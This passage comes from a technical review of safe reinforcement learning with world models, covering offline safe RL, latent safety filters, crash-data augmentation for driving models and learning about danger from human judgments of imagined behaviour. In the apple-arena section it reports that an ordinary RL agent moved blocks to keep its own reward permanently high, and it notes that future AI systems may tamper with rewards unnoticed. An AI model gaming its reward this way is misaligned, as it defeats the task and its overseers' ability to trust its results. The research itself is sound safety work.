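PROCO's advantage shrinks as the data include more real violations. With 10% of the unsafe data restored, PROCO had a cost of about 0.75 and a reward of 0.14, while FISOR had a cost of about 6.9 and a reward of 0.44. PROCO remained far safer at 20% and 50%. With all the unsafe data restored, the choice between them became a trade-off, as PROCO was safer but earned less reward.

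PROCO's cost rose moderately as unsafe data increased. Xue and colleagues suggest that the policy picked up some of the unsafe actions because it learns by imitation. More examples of accidents improve the danger critic, but they can give the policy worse behaviour to copy.

The imagined violations are less useful to algorithms that only limit the expected cost. One of these is BCQ-Lag, which OASIS builds on. PROCO cut its cost from 8.66 to 3.08, but BCQ-Lag was still safe on only two of the 17 tasks.

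### Treating the unknown as a failure

PROCO works only if someone can describe the danger in terms of the robot's measurements. It can't use camera images, because Xue and colleagues judge that current models do not produce accurate enough cost functions for them. *Latent safety filters*, which can use camera images, leave the policy unchanged and check each action before the robot carries it out, replacing it with a safer one if necessary. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the feasibility analysis to situations simulated by a latent world model, with a learned classifier to recognise failures.

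Errors in the model carry over to such a filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never show it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulates the car driving into that area, the car jumps to a safe position outside, so the filter treats driving in as harmless. PROCO would have the same problem with this model, because the simulation would contain no violation to learn from.

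UNISafe resolves the conflict in the opposite way to PROCO, by treating an uncertain prediction as a failure in itself. An ensemble estimates the uncertainty of each imagined step, and any step above a threshold counts as a failure, just like a known accident. Unlike a penalty on reward, this feeds into the feasibility analysis, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer keep uncertainty below the threshold.

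UNISafe uses held-out recordings to set the threshold so that most familiar trajectories stay below it. In a test with 1,000 trajectories that never entered the forbidden area, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

UNISafe was also tested on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results in the table cover 1,000 starting positions.

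| Filter | Failed (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| UNISafe, both | 20 | 8 | 38 |

The third row, where everything unfamiliar is treated as a failure, is the closest to learning from a record without accidents. This reduced the failure rate by about a third, roughly as much as a classifier trained on real failures did. UNISafe, which uses both signals, did better, but it still failed in one attempt in five, intervened much more often and ran out of time more often. A version of COMBO adapted to this task had the same failure rate as no filter, so lowering the values of unfamiliar actions was no substitute for identifying failures.

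The main objection to UNISafe's approach is that unfamiliar actions are often harmless. UNISafe will block a shortcut missing from the data whether it is safe or fatal, whereas PROCO would leave its danger estimate unchanged if all its networks predicted a safe outcome. However, PROCO has no defence against an error that all its networks share, and UNISafe catches such an error only if its networks disagree about something else.

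*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious the robot is while it operates. Its filter compares each predicted state with the one inferred from the next real observation, and uses the errors to set how wide a range of outcomes to allow for. This helps only once the robot is acting, and the first large error may occur during the accident that the filter is meant to prevent.

A safety filter can also be too cautious for a reason that better calibration can't fix. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the world model's compressed representation preserves. If that representation is the same for a cart that can still stop and one that can't, a filter strict enough to reject the second must also reject the first.

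## Can a model trained on safe outcomes predict an accident?

PROCO had to generate accidents because its recordings stopped before one could happen. Driving logs continue past the dangerous moment, but they nearly always show it ending without an accident. A world model trained on them may learn that dangerous situations end safely, and so predict a safe outcome whether the car brakes or drives on.

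### Survivorship bias

Drivers or safety operators usually resolve serious conflicts on the road before anyone is hurt. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls the resulting distortion in the training data *survivorship bias*.

A model trained on safe outcomes can underestimate a danger that the driver saw but the recording doesn't show. In an invented example, a test car meets another car at a junction 100 times. In 80 encounters, the other driver gives way and the test driver carries on. In the other 20, the test driver sees the other driver looking at a phone, and brakes. All 100 encounters end safely. If the recorded images are too coarse to show the phone, the model learns that carrying on is safe, because the other car gave way every time the test driver did so. However, a policy that always carried on would crash in 20% of encounters.

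A log ten times as long would not correct the error, because it would contain the same pattern. An ensemble would not expose it either, because all its networks would share it. This error differs from hallucinations caused by poor coverage, since the log covers this junction well and only the outcomes are one-sided.

The bias does most harm when a car uses the model to choose its actions. If the model predicts that both braking and driving on will end safely, driving on looks better because it makes more progress.

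### Adding real crashes to the training data

The study's remedy is a *neutral world model*, which is meant to favour neither safe nor dangerous outcomes. This video diffusion model takes the current image from a front camera and a planned path for the car, and generates 25 frames covering about four seconds. An engineer can also draw boxes that specify how other road users move. Without these boxes, the model predicts that movement itself.

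The training data include 7,700 clips from nuScenes, a public dataset of routine city driving. MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from inside cars, supplied another 6,194 clips of crashes and 1,745 of normal driving from earlier in the same videos. Because most driving is straight ahead, the training procedure repeated every clip of a turn five times. With these repeats, crashes made up 41% of the training samples, far more than in real traffic.

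More crash footage is not enough if training pays little attention to the crash. The usual loss counts every part of the image equally, so buildings and road surface dominate it, while a collision may depend on a pedestrian who fills a small patch. The study therefore multiplies the error at each point by a weight

$$W = 1 + qA$$

Here A is large where a box marks another road user, and q is 1 if the frame has boxes and 0 otherwise. The background keeps a weight of 1, so the model still learns ordinary scenes.

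This extra weight made the generated road users, especially pedestrians, follow prescribed movements more closely. In one test on 158 nuScenes scenes, a separate program planned new paths that brought a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the car. For each metre that the planned path shifted sideways, generated vehicles moved about 0.96 metres and generated pedestrians moved 0.84 metres. An engineer can therefore use the model to turn a recorded safe scene into a dangerous one, but this is easier than predicting a collision that hasn't been prescribed.

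### Half a second before impact

The study tested foresight on 100 MM-AU videos held out of training, each ending in a crash that involved the car with the camera. Predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The neutral world model and two earlier driving models, Vista and GEM, received the current image and the car's recorded path, but no boxes. Human reviewers judged whether each generated video contained a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

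Predicting from half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%, compared with 86% for the neutral world model. Vista and GEM did even worse at longer lead times. Uncertainty about the future can't explain failures so close to impact, because a car at 72 km/h covers 10 metres in half a second and the car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop.

In the earlier models' videos without a collision, the generated car most often left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping in time. In other videos the scene froze, or both vehicles moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed. Together these failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest, the other road user changed course or disappeared. In one real crash, a van crossed the car's path, but the van vanished in Vista's video and the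 car stopped in GEM's.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret than its direction. The test videos come from the same collection as the crash clips used to train the new model, whereas Vista and GEM were trained on routine driving. The study also didn't test a version of the new model trained without crashes, so its results don't separate the effect of the crash clips from that of the extra loss weight or other design differences.

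The recorded path may also have helped. The models receive it as four positions, the first about 0.8 seconds after the prediction starts, so in the half-second test all four come after the impact. A path that ends abruptly could indicate a crash, and a model trained on thousands of crashes might have learned to recognise this. The study smooths the paths, which weakens the clue but may not remove it.

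### False alarms

Because a model that predicted a crash in every video would score 100% on that test, the study also tested the models on 50 crash-free clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes. On the MM-AU clips, which look like the accident videos, the neutral world model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each earlier model. On nuScenes, none of the three models exceeded 1%. The neutral model therefore responds to what is happening in the scene rather than simply associating this style of footage with accidents.

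With only 50 clips, a measured false-alarm rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 19%. Even 1% would be high in daily use. Suppose one four-second stretch of driving in 10,000 is about to end in a crash. Out of a million stretches, a model that caught 86% of crashes and raised false alarms on 1% of safe stretches would correctly predict 86 crashes and wrongly predict about 10,000. A car that braked hard at each prediction would nearly always brake unnecessarily. False alarms do less harm when the car uses predictions only to compare paths, because a falsely predicted collision then matters only if it changes which path ranks best.

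### Choosing between two actions

The study went on to use the model for exactly this comparison. For each candidate path, the model generates a video, and a program detects the other road users in it and estimates their distances. It then computes a score:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. T measures how long the car keeps at least a metre of clearance, P rewards appropriate progress and C rewards comfort. S is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre. If that happens t seconds into the video, S is t/8, so a predicted collision after one second removes seven eighths of the score.

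P rewards appropriate progress, which means slowing down if the model predicts that driving on will lead to a conflict, and moving ahead otherwise. A model that misses a conflict therefore overestimates the reward in two ways, by leaving out the collision penalty and by rewarding the speed that causes the collision.

The first test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic scenes. Two driving policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed a path in 200 scenes. In every scene, one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, and each policy had the better path in half the scenes. Paths chosen with the neutral world model averaged 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for a perfect choice. These averages imply that the neutral world model picked the better path in very roughly four of every five scenes, and Vista in about three.

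The second test used a research van in Wisconsin. In six trials, testers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path. Some trials had snow on the ground, and in some the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. Each recording provided ten test moments, five before the dummy started to cross and five during the crossing. At each moment the models chose between driving on and braking, and the human operator's action counted as correct.

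Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly every time. The neutral world model did so in 90% of cases, and its three errors were all decisions to brake too early, at the last moment before the dummy moved. During the crossing, the neutral world model always chose to brake, while Vista did so in only 30% of cases. In one example, Vista scored continuing to drive at 0.75 and braking at 0.59, because in its video the dummy stayed at a constant distance from the van. The neutral world model scored them at 0.06 and 0.98.

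Neither model controlled the van. During the crossing, the operator had already begun to slow down, so the result does not show that the model would have braked in time by itself. The van also approached at only 2 to 4 metres per second. The 30 decisions in each group come from six trials, so they are weaker evidence than 30 separate encounters. Still, the test avoids the possible clue in the accident videos, because neither candidate path includes the effects of an impact.

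In all these experiments, the world model helps to choose between actions that something else has proposed. The study does not train a policy on the imagined crashes. Training one this way would leave far more room for model exploitation than choosing between two candidates. It would also be slow, because the model takes about 23 seconds to generate one clip. A single graphics processor would need almost four weeks to produce 100,000 clips.

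### Training a policy on counterfactual crashes

In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) do aim to train the policy. They attribute the limited success of reinforcement learning in driving to an "optimistic bias" in world models. Their remedy is an "Impartial World Model", which they use to refine a policy after its initial training. The model's training data include counterfactual crashes, which could have followed from a recorded scene but did not. The supplement describes Counterfactual Synthesis, the procedure that generates these crashes, and the resulting dataset, nuScenes-CF.

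Starting from recorded scenes keeps the roads and traffic realistic. The crashes are only as realistic as the procedure that adds them, unlike the filmed collisions in MM-AU. Yan and colleagues also introduce a Risk Foreseeing Benchmark, which tests whether a world model predicts danger. Good results on it support the first half of their argument, that the model can learn to predict accidents, but a separate test is needed to show whether the policy becomes safer on real roads.

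Policies can also benefit from training in a learned driving simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) fine-tunes a driving policy with reinforcement learning inside a world model built from NAVSIM scenes. It reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios than existing driving policies in simulations of separate test scenes. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from dangerous situations generated by the world model.

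*PerlAD* (2026) trains a driving policy in a simulator that predicts how other road users will react to the car. The policy outperformed earlier imitation-based methods in simulated tests where it controlled the car. But the world model does not explicitly represent extreme adversarial behaviour, such as a driver swerving into the car's lane. The results are therefore stronger evidence for training on reactions to the car's own actions than for training on rare attacks or serious mistakes by others.

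### Bad driving from a simulator

Researchers can safely record mistakes in an ordinary simulator. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta et al., 2025) combines 4 million clips of web driving videos and 85,000 NAVSIM clips with 88,000 from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. In CARLA, one policy drives competently and another picks its steering and speed at random, so it crashes and drives off the road.

The model learns what streets look like from the real videos and what happens after bad steering from the CARLA simulator. A model trained in CARLA alone would generalise poorly because simulated streets look different from real ones. Yang and colleagues also use CARLA to train a reward model, which estimates from a video how seriously the driver has broken the simulator's rules. This model can then score the videos that ReSim generates from real scenes.

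Unlike the neutral world model study, ReSim includes a version trained without the added dangerous data. The test was again to choose between two driving policies, Transfuser and LTF, in 300 NAVSIM scenes where only one succeeded. The scores use the same NAVSIM measure, multiplied by 100.

| How the path was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Vista's predictions | 59.2 |
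| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulator data | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Adding the simulated driving raised ReSim's score by 4.4 points, but most of its improvement over Vista came from other features. Averaging the two paths, which needs no world model, also did better than Vista. These figures can't be compared directly with those of the neutral world model, because that model chose between different policies in different scenes.

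The simulator data also helped the generated car follow its instructions. On real Waymo recordings that ReSim had not trained on, the error in the path fell from 1.18 to 0.86, even when the path came from a competent driver. Dangerous paths have no real video for comparison, so Yang and colleagues asked people to judge the generated videos, and the judges preferred ReSim's to the alternatives. This shows that the videos look plausible, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a real crash would be. Yang and colleagues leave open how to train a policy inside ReSim.

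### A driver who fails to give way

Random steering mainly produces accidents that the car causes itself, but many real accidents begin with another road user's actions. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) start with a recorded scene that ended safely and ask which road user kept it safe. Their model uses an overhead map of positions, without camera images.

For two vehicles approaching the same crossing, CounterScene calculates a danger score:

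$$s = \frac{v}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

Here v is their relative speed and Δt is the difference between their arrival times in seconds. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the score is 5 if they arrive 1.5 seconds apart and 10 if they arrive 0.5 seconds apart. CounterScene selects the road user with the highest score. While a diffusion model generates the scene, guidance draws that road user towards the crossing and reduces Δt. The other road users react as the model has learned from ordinary traffic.

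Changing only one road user helps keep the scene realistic, and a further term discourages jerky movement. In 100 nuScenes scenes, CounterScene caused a collision in 22.7% over horizons of 8 to 10 seconds. The rate was 12.3% for CCDiff, an earlier method that also alters selected road users, and 15.3% for STRIVE, which optimises everyone's paths to produce a collision. CounterScene's paths also stayed closest to the recorded ones, with an average deviation of 1.88, against 2.09 for CCDiff and 2.72 for STRIVE. All these figures come from the most dangerous of 16 attempts per scene, so the collision rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds.

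The choice of road user affected realism more than danger. In a separate comparison, choosing by danger score instead of at random raised the share of scenes with a collision only from 10% to 11%, but it lowered the average deviation from 1.02 to 0.72. Random choice led to larger deviations because forcing an uninvolved driver into a collision requires a much stranger path.

On scenes from nuPlan, another driving dataset, CounterScene and CCDiff both reached a collision rate of 40.2% after seven seconds, and CounterScene again stayed closer to the recordings. But closeness to a safe recording is an imperfect measure of realism, because a driver in a real emergency may swerve or brake in ways that differ sharply from the recording. Jing and colleagues use their scenes to test driving systems and do not train a policy on them.

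Training against hostile traffic makes realism more important. *CAT* (2023), an earlier method, trains a driving policy with reinforcement learning while changing how the other vehicles behave to cause collisions. It restricts them to behaviour that could occur in real traffic, because the policy would otherwise be of no use on the road. For example, if any car might ram the policy's vehicle at any time, the policy might learn never to enter a junction.

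### Crash records

Statistics and reconstructions of real crashes can show what realistic danger looks like. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* that simulated attackers often keep accelerating until they hit the car, whereas real drivers tend to notice the danger and brake before impact.

CrashSim starts with an ordinary nuScenes scene. A vision-language model uses national statistics on crash types to suggest a plausible conflict. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash from a small library of reconstructed real crashes and uses its timing and relative motion to guide a diffusion model. The diffusion model therefore doesn't need to be trained on a large set of crash trajectories.

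CrashSim's crashes resembled real ones less when either its crash library or its vision-language model was removed. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the sequence leading to and including the collision in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% in CrashSim's without the crash library. Without the vision-language model, the difference between the simulated and real mixtures of crash types rose from 0.093 to 0.281, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is completely different. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because the scenes appear to be judged against the same crash statistics used to guide them.

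Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to produce nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. The normalised scores of five driving systems spanned a range of 0.58 on nuCrash, compared with 0.08 on ordinary scenes, so nuCrash separated the systems much better. Peng and colleagues list making the surrounding vehicles more reactive and using the crashes for training as future work.

Written crash reports are more plentiful, but they lack sensor recordings. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses them as precedents. Given a driving scene and a proposed action, the system retrieves similar reports and ordinary driving records. A vision-language model then judges whether the action is unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, or reasonable. People labelled 1,275 scene-action pairs for comparison.

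| Precedents available | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

The crash reports made the system much less overcautious, but it also missed more danger. Patrikar and colleagues found that many of these misses occurred when none of the retrieved reports closely matched the scene. The model seemed to rate a scene as safe because it had retrieved no similar crash. This resembles survivorship bias, even though the system had access to crashes. A version that also considered alternative actions reduced the share of unsafe actions judged reasonable from 36% to 24%.

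The reports describe real events, so they don't raise the same concern about realism as generated crashes. Their main limitation is coverage, which Patrikar and colleagues expect a larger collection to improve. The experiment concerns judgments about actions and does not use the reports to train a driving policy.

### Waymo's world model

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, relies on general video to fill gaps in its own driving logs. In February 2026, it introduced a world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, further training adapts Genie 3's knowledge to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements). Waymo's model can generate scenes such as flooded streets, tornadoes and an elephant on the road.

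Waymo (2026) says in its announcement that its system has driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Engineers can change a simulation with a written prompt, a different driving action or a new arrangement of the road and traffic. In one example, the simulation follows a real event, then continues with generated camera and lidar data as the car avoids a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction. The real recording ties the scene to an actual road, but once the generated data begins, the model determines how the other vehicle moves.

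Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo wants its driving system to train on such rare cases, which would go beyond testing and selecting actions. However, the evidence is limited to company statements and demonstrations, and even an impressive video of a near miss does not show how often the model predicts collisions correctly.

Training on general video may make a model less dependent on the safe endings in driving logs, since such video can include accidents. But ReSim, which also started from a general video generator, still improved when Yang and colleagues added dangerous driving mistakes from the CARLA simulator. Genie 3 may have learned more about accidents than that generator, but testing this would require the same kind of comparison with real crashes that revealed the bias in Vista and GEM.

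## How can people teach an agent about danger by judging imagined behaviour?

PROCO relies on a written cost function to identify danger, but it is hard to write a rule that detects "too close to the edge" from the pixels of a camera image. People can recognise such scenes, and a world model can show them dangerous behaviour that never took place.

### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. It starts without a reward function or a list of unsafe states:

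1. Record trajectories in the real environment and train a world model on them.
2. Search for an imagined trajectory whose labels would be informative.
3. Show it to a person, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train an ensemble of networks, the reward model, to predict these labels.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated reward model, until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
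6. Run the agent in the real environment, where it plans ahead in the world model and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The predicted reward is the average of the three labels' values, weighted by their probabilities. In one of the test tasks, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks assign a step a 60% probability of being neutral, 30% of being good and 10% of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The agent will tend to avoid the step even though it is three times as likely to be good as unsafe. Unlike in constrained optimisation, danger is part of the reward here, so enough good steps can outweigh an unsafe one.

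### Choosing what to ask

The search in step 2 looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J(τ) measures how useful the labels would be, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the world model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. In every round, ReQueST generates one trajectory for each of four versions of J.

One version selects imagined trajectories with high predicted reward. If the person labels one of these as neutral or unsafe, the label corrects an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited. Another version selects novel trajectories, meaning those far from everything the person has already labelled.

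The other two look for low predicted reward and for disagreement among the reward model's networks, and they are the most useful for finding danger. Recorded behaviour may contain few unsafe states, and an agent that pursues reward rarely enters them, but a search for low reward targets them directly. In a car-racing game, it produced clips of the car leaving the road as fast as possible. However, it can find only dangers that the reward model already predicts low reward for. A search for disagreement can also find dangers that the reward model has not learned about, because the networks have no labels there to make them agree. Once the reward model has learned roughly where the danger is, the networks disagree mostly at its boundary, and new labels make that boundary more precise.

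Methods such as MOPO penalise disagreement instead, because MOPO's ensemble predicts what will happen next and offline training cannot settle disagreements about that. A person can settle a disagreement in ReQueST's ensemble with one answer, since it is about whether an outcome is good.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled each step according to the true reward. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained in a corner far from a trap and then had to reach its goal from a starting point near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that were limited to labels on real trajectories from the training environment recognised no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

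The navigation result provides little evidence about learned world models, because Reddy and colleagues programmed the dynamics by hand. With λ at zero, the imagined behaviour in a question could also jump from the start to any point on the map in a single step. They describe the task as a sanity check.

Car racing was a better test because it used a world model learned from images. At first, the search produced incomprehensible clips, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by starting each clip from a recorded state and tying later states more closely to the world model's predictions. ReQueST then outperformed the baselines. Removing the search for low reward reduced performance most in this game, whereas in the navigation task only removing the search for disagreement reduced it.

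### Real people and a cliff edge

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the agent must not touch two blocks. The distance between the blocks determines the reward signal the agent receives, so moving them would be tampering with its own reward.

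Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid danger, and their 15,000 trajectories trained the world model. A contractor then judged 50-frame imagined clips by drawing a *reward sketch*, a curve between −1 and 1 that rates each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The next 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward, but not from ReQueST's searches for disagreement or novelty. The 700 sketches took 10 person-hours in total.

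People's sketches rewarded being near an apple, so under that reward alone the best policy would have been to stand next to one. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a programmed bonus for eating the apple.

In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary online reinforcement learning with the true rewards ate all three, but first fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in its best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, all of them contractors' mistakes during data collection. In the arena with the blocks, the ordinary agent moved them apart to keep its reward permanently high and barely attempted the task. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although its agent still touched the blocks, especially in the smaller arenas.

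Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The agent's safety after training hardly changed. The world model only had to show the agent approaching the edge, because the contractor knew what would happen next and drew a negative reward. PROCO's world model, by contrast, has to predict the violation itself.

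Teaching an agent about danger by judging imagined behaviour depends on people being able to see the danger approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that a world model might learn about such accidents from ones that do little damage, such as dropping plastic cups.

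The type of feedback also mattered. When people could only label clips as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few good examples. A sketch provides information even when the agent only moves closer to an apple.

### Playing inside the world model

ReQueST's search is slow, and the person has to wait for each new round of clips. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let the person create the clips instead. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

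1. Train a world model on recorded episodes.
2. Have a person play inside the world model, deliberately including unsafe behaviour.
3. Cut pairs of short clips from this play, ask the person which is better and why, and train a reward model on the answers.
4. Run the agent in the real environment, planning with both models.

The main task was the same car-racing game that Reddy and colleagues used. The recorded data were 600 episodes of human play. The person then drove inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. A harder version of the task added potholes and other cars.

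The reward model learns from comparisons through a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Training moves this probability towards a label μ, which depends on the person's reason, or *justification*. If clip 1 is safe and clip 2 is not, μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers clip 1 because the car gets further, μ is 0.75. If both are unsafe or equally good, μ is 0.5.

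A label of 0.75 pulls the difference between R₁ and R₂ towards ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, no finite difference matches the label exactly, so training keeps pushing the rewards of the safe and unsafe clips further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that safety labels have a stronger effect on a reward model that does not yet clearly favour either clip, and conclude that the model will prioritise safety. But a stronger effect in training does not guarantee that the model will rank clips correctly in a new scene.

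### Does DROPJ improve on ReQueST?

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested several intermediate methods to separate the effects of the changes. DROS uses clips from human play but keeps ReQueST's three labels. DROPe uses preferences without reasons. One main labeller supplied the feedback for these comparisons, and each trained agent drove ten test episodes. The table shows how long each method took to reach its best model.

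| Method | Source of clips | Feedback | Time to create clips | Time to give feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Computer search | Three labels | 242 min | 102 min |
| DROS | Human play | Three labels | 5 min | 61 min |
| DROPe | Human play | Preferences | 5 min | 62 min |
| DROPJ | Human play | Preferences and reasons | 5 min | 66 min |

DROPJ needed about 71 minutes in total, compared with nearly six hours for ReQueST. The evidence that human play also produces better driving is weaker. DROS earned a higher average return than ReQueST for every number of labels tested, but the difference between their best models was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), and they drove on the grass about equally often.

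Preferences led to higher returns than labels for the same feedback time, but they did not clearly keep the car on the road until reasons were added. With reasons, DROPJ drove on the grass significantly less than the methods that used preferences alone, and it slowed down for bends, but it earned a significantly lower return than DROPe. A DROPJ agent trained on a second annotator's answers to the same questions averaged a return of 2,086 and never touched the grass, much like the original. An agent trained online with the true reward reached about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

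In the harder version, the labeller also named the most serious danger in each pair, and each danger had its own weight. Lowering the weights for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on the grass but caused more contact with both. Lowering only the grass weight had the opposite effect. This small change matters because a difference of 3.9 between the pair's scores matches a label of 0.98, but no finite difference matches a label of 1. Lowering the weight for cars alone also made the agent hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

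Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe because the agent never acts in the real environment, but that description leaves out the recorded episodes, which included deliberate mistakes. For tasks outside games, they suggest using past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier.

Other research supports asking for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) reports that adding reasons to preference feedback made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines under distribution shift. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that assuming preferences mix several unknown aims is more realistic than expecting separate feedback about safety. DROPJ avoids this ambiguity only because its labeller answers an explicit question about safety.

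### When the scene is impossible

Annotators can skip a clip that makes no sense. DROPJ's two annotators both saw 600 pairs of clips and skipped the same 172 because of hallucinations, ambiguous behaviour or other problems. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of pairs where both clips were safe. The 2% is low partly because they had skipped the hardest cases.

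Rahtz and colleagues found that their world model generated blocks in arbitrary places if the real ones were not visible in the first frame. They changed the agent's starting positions so that the blocks would be visible from the start.

Subtler errors are harder to handle. In the earlier example, a model that overestimates a car's braking shows it stopping just short of a queue. A person would label that clip safe, which is correct for what it shows. But the label does not correct the model's faulty dynamics, and the agent then plans with the same model. Replanning from new observations, as DROPJ does every four steps, limits how far such errors build up, but it cannot prevent a crash once the car is unable to stop in time.

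### When the person misses the danger

Wrong answers do the most harm when they concern unsafe clips. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ still kept the car almost entirely off the grass. It failed when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. To catch wrong answers, they propose training several reward models on verified answers and asking the person to check any new answer that contradicts the models. In a preliminary test, this method caught clear oversights.

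Short clips can also end before any harm occurs. DROPJ's clips last 20 steps, or about 0.6 seconds at the speed of the game. In the earlier example, the braking car that starts 15 metres from the queue takes longer than that to hit it, so a clip could end before the impact, though a person may still see it coming. In the harder racing game, the labeller's ordinary preferences counted against clips in which the car was heading for a distant obstacle, which Kazantzidis and colleagues think indirectly improved safety.

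Harm that develops over months leaves no such clue. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be unable to judge an agent that manages public transport or a sequence of drug treatments. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise. Both papers refer to research on helping people evaluate behaviour they cannot judge unaided, but neither tests such a method.

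### Is the labelling worth its cost?

In the apple experiment, recording the exploration data needed to train the world model took 16 times as long as drawing the sketches, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. The exploration was monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. Spreading the work over more people would help, but Rahtz and colleagues note that few people can safely explore some tasks, such as flying a helicopter.

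Choosing questions more carefully can reduce how much labelling people have to do. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) select both the situation to ask about and the form of the question, taking into account how much effort each form requires from the person.

Researchers can also do without imagined clips. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a policy on offline data directly from preferences and safety labels, without separate reward and cost models. They report better results than offline safe methods that are given the true reward and cost.

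Rahtz and colleagues argue against relying on recorded trajectories alone, because people could then label only what the dataset contains, and nobody could test the agent without using a simulator or risking real accidents. Their world model only partly solves the testing problem. It could produce clips good enough to label, but over a whole episode it did not stay coherent or match the real environment closely enough to show whether the finished agent was safe.

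## Do results obtained inside a world model hold outside it?

A policy may score highly inside a world model only because it exploits the model's errors, so both the policy and the model need to be tested against something outside the model.

### What a test has to show

Results from a world model are reliable if policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, and if the model misses few real dangers and predicts few dangers that don't exist. A policy trained in the model should also perform better in deployment than the policy it replaces.

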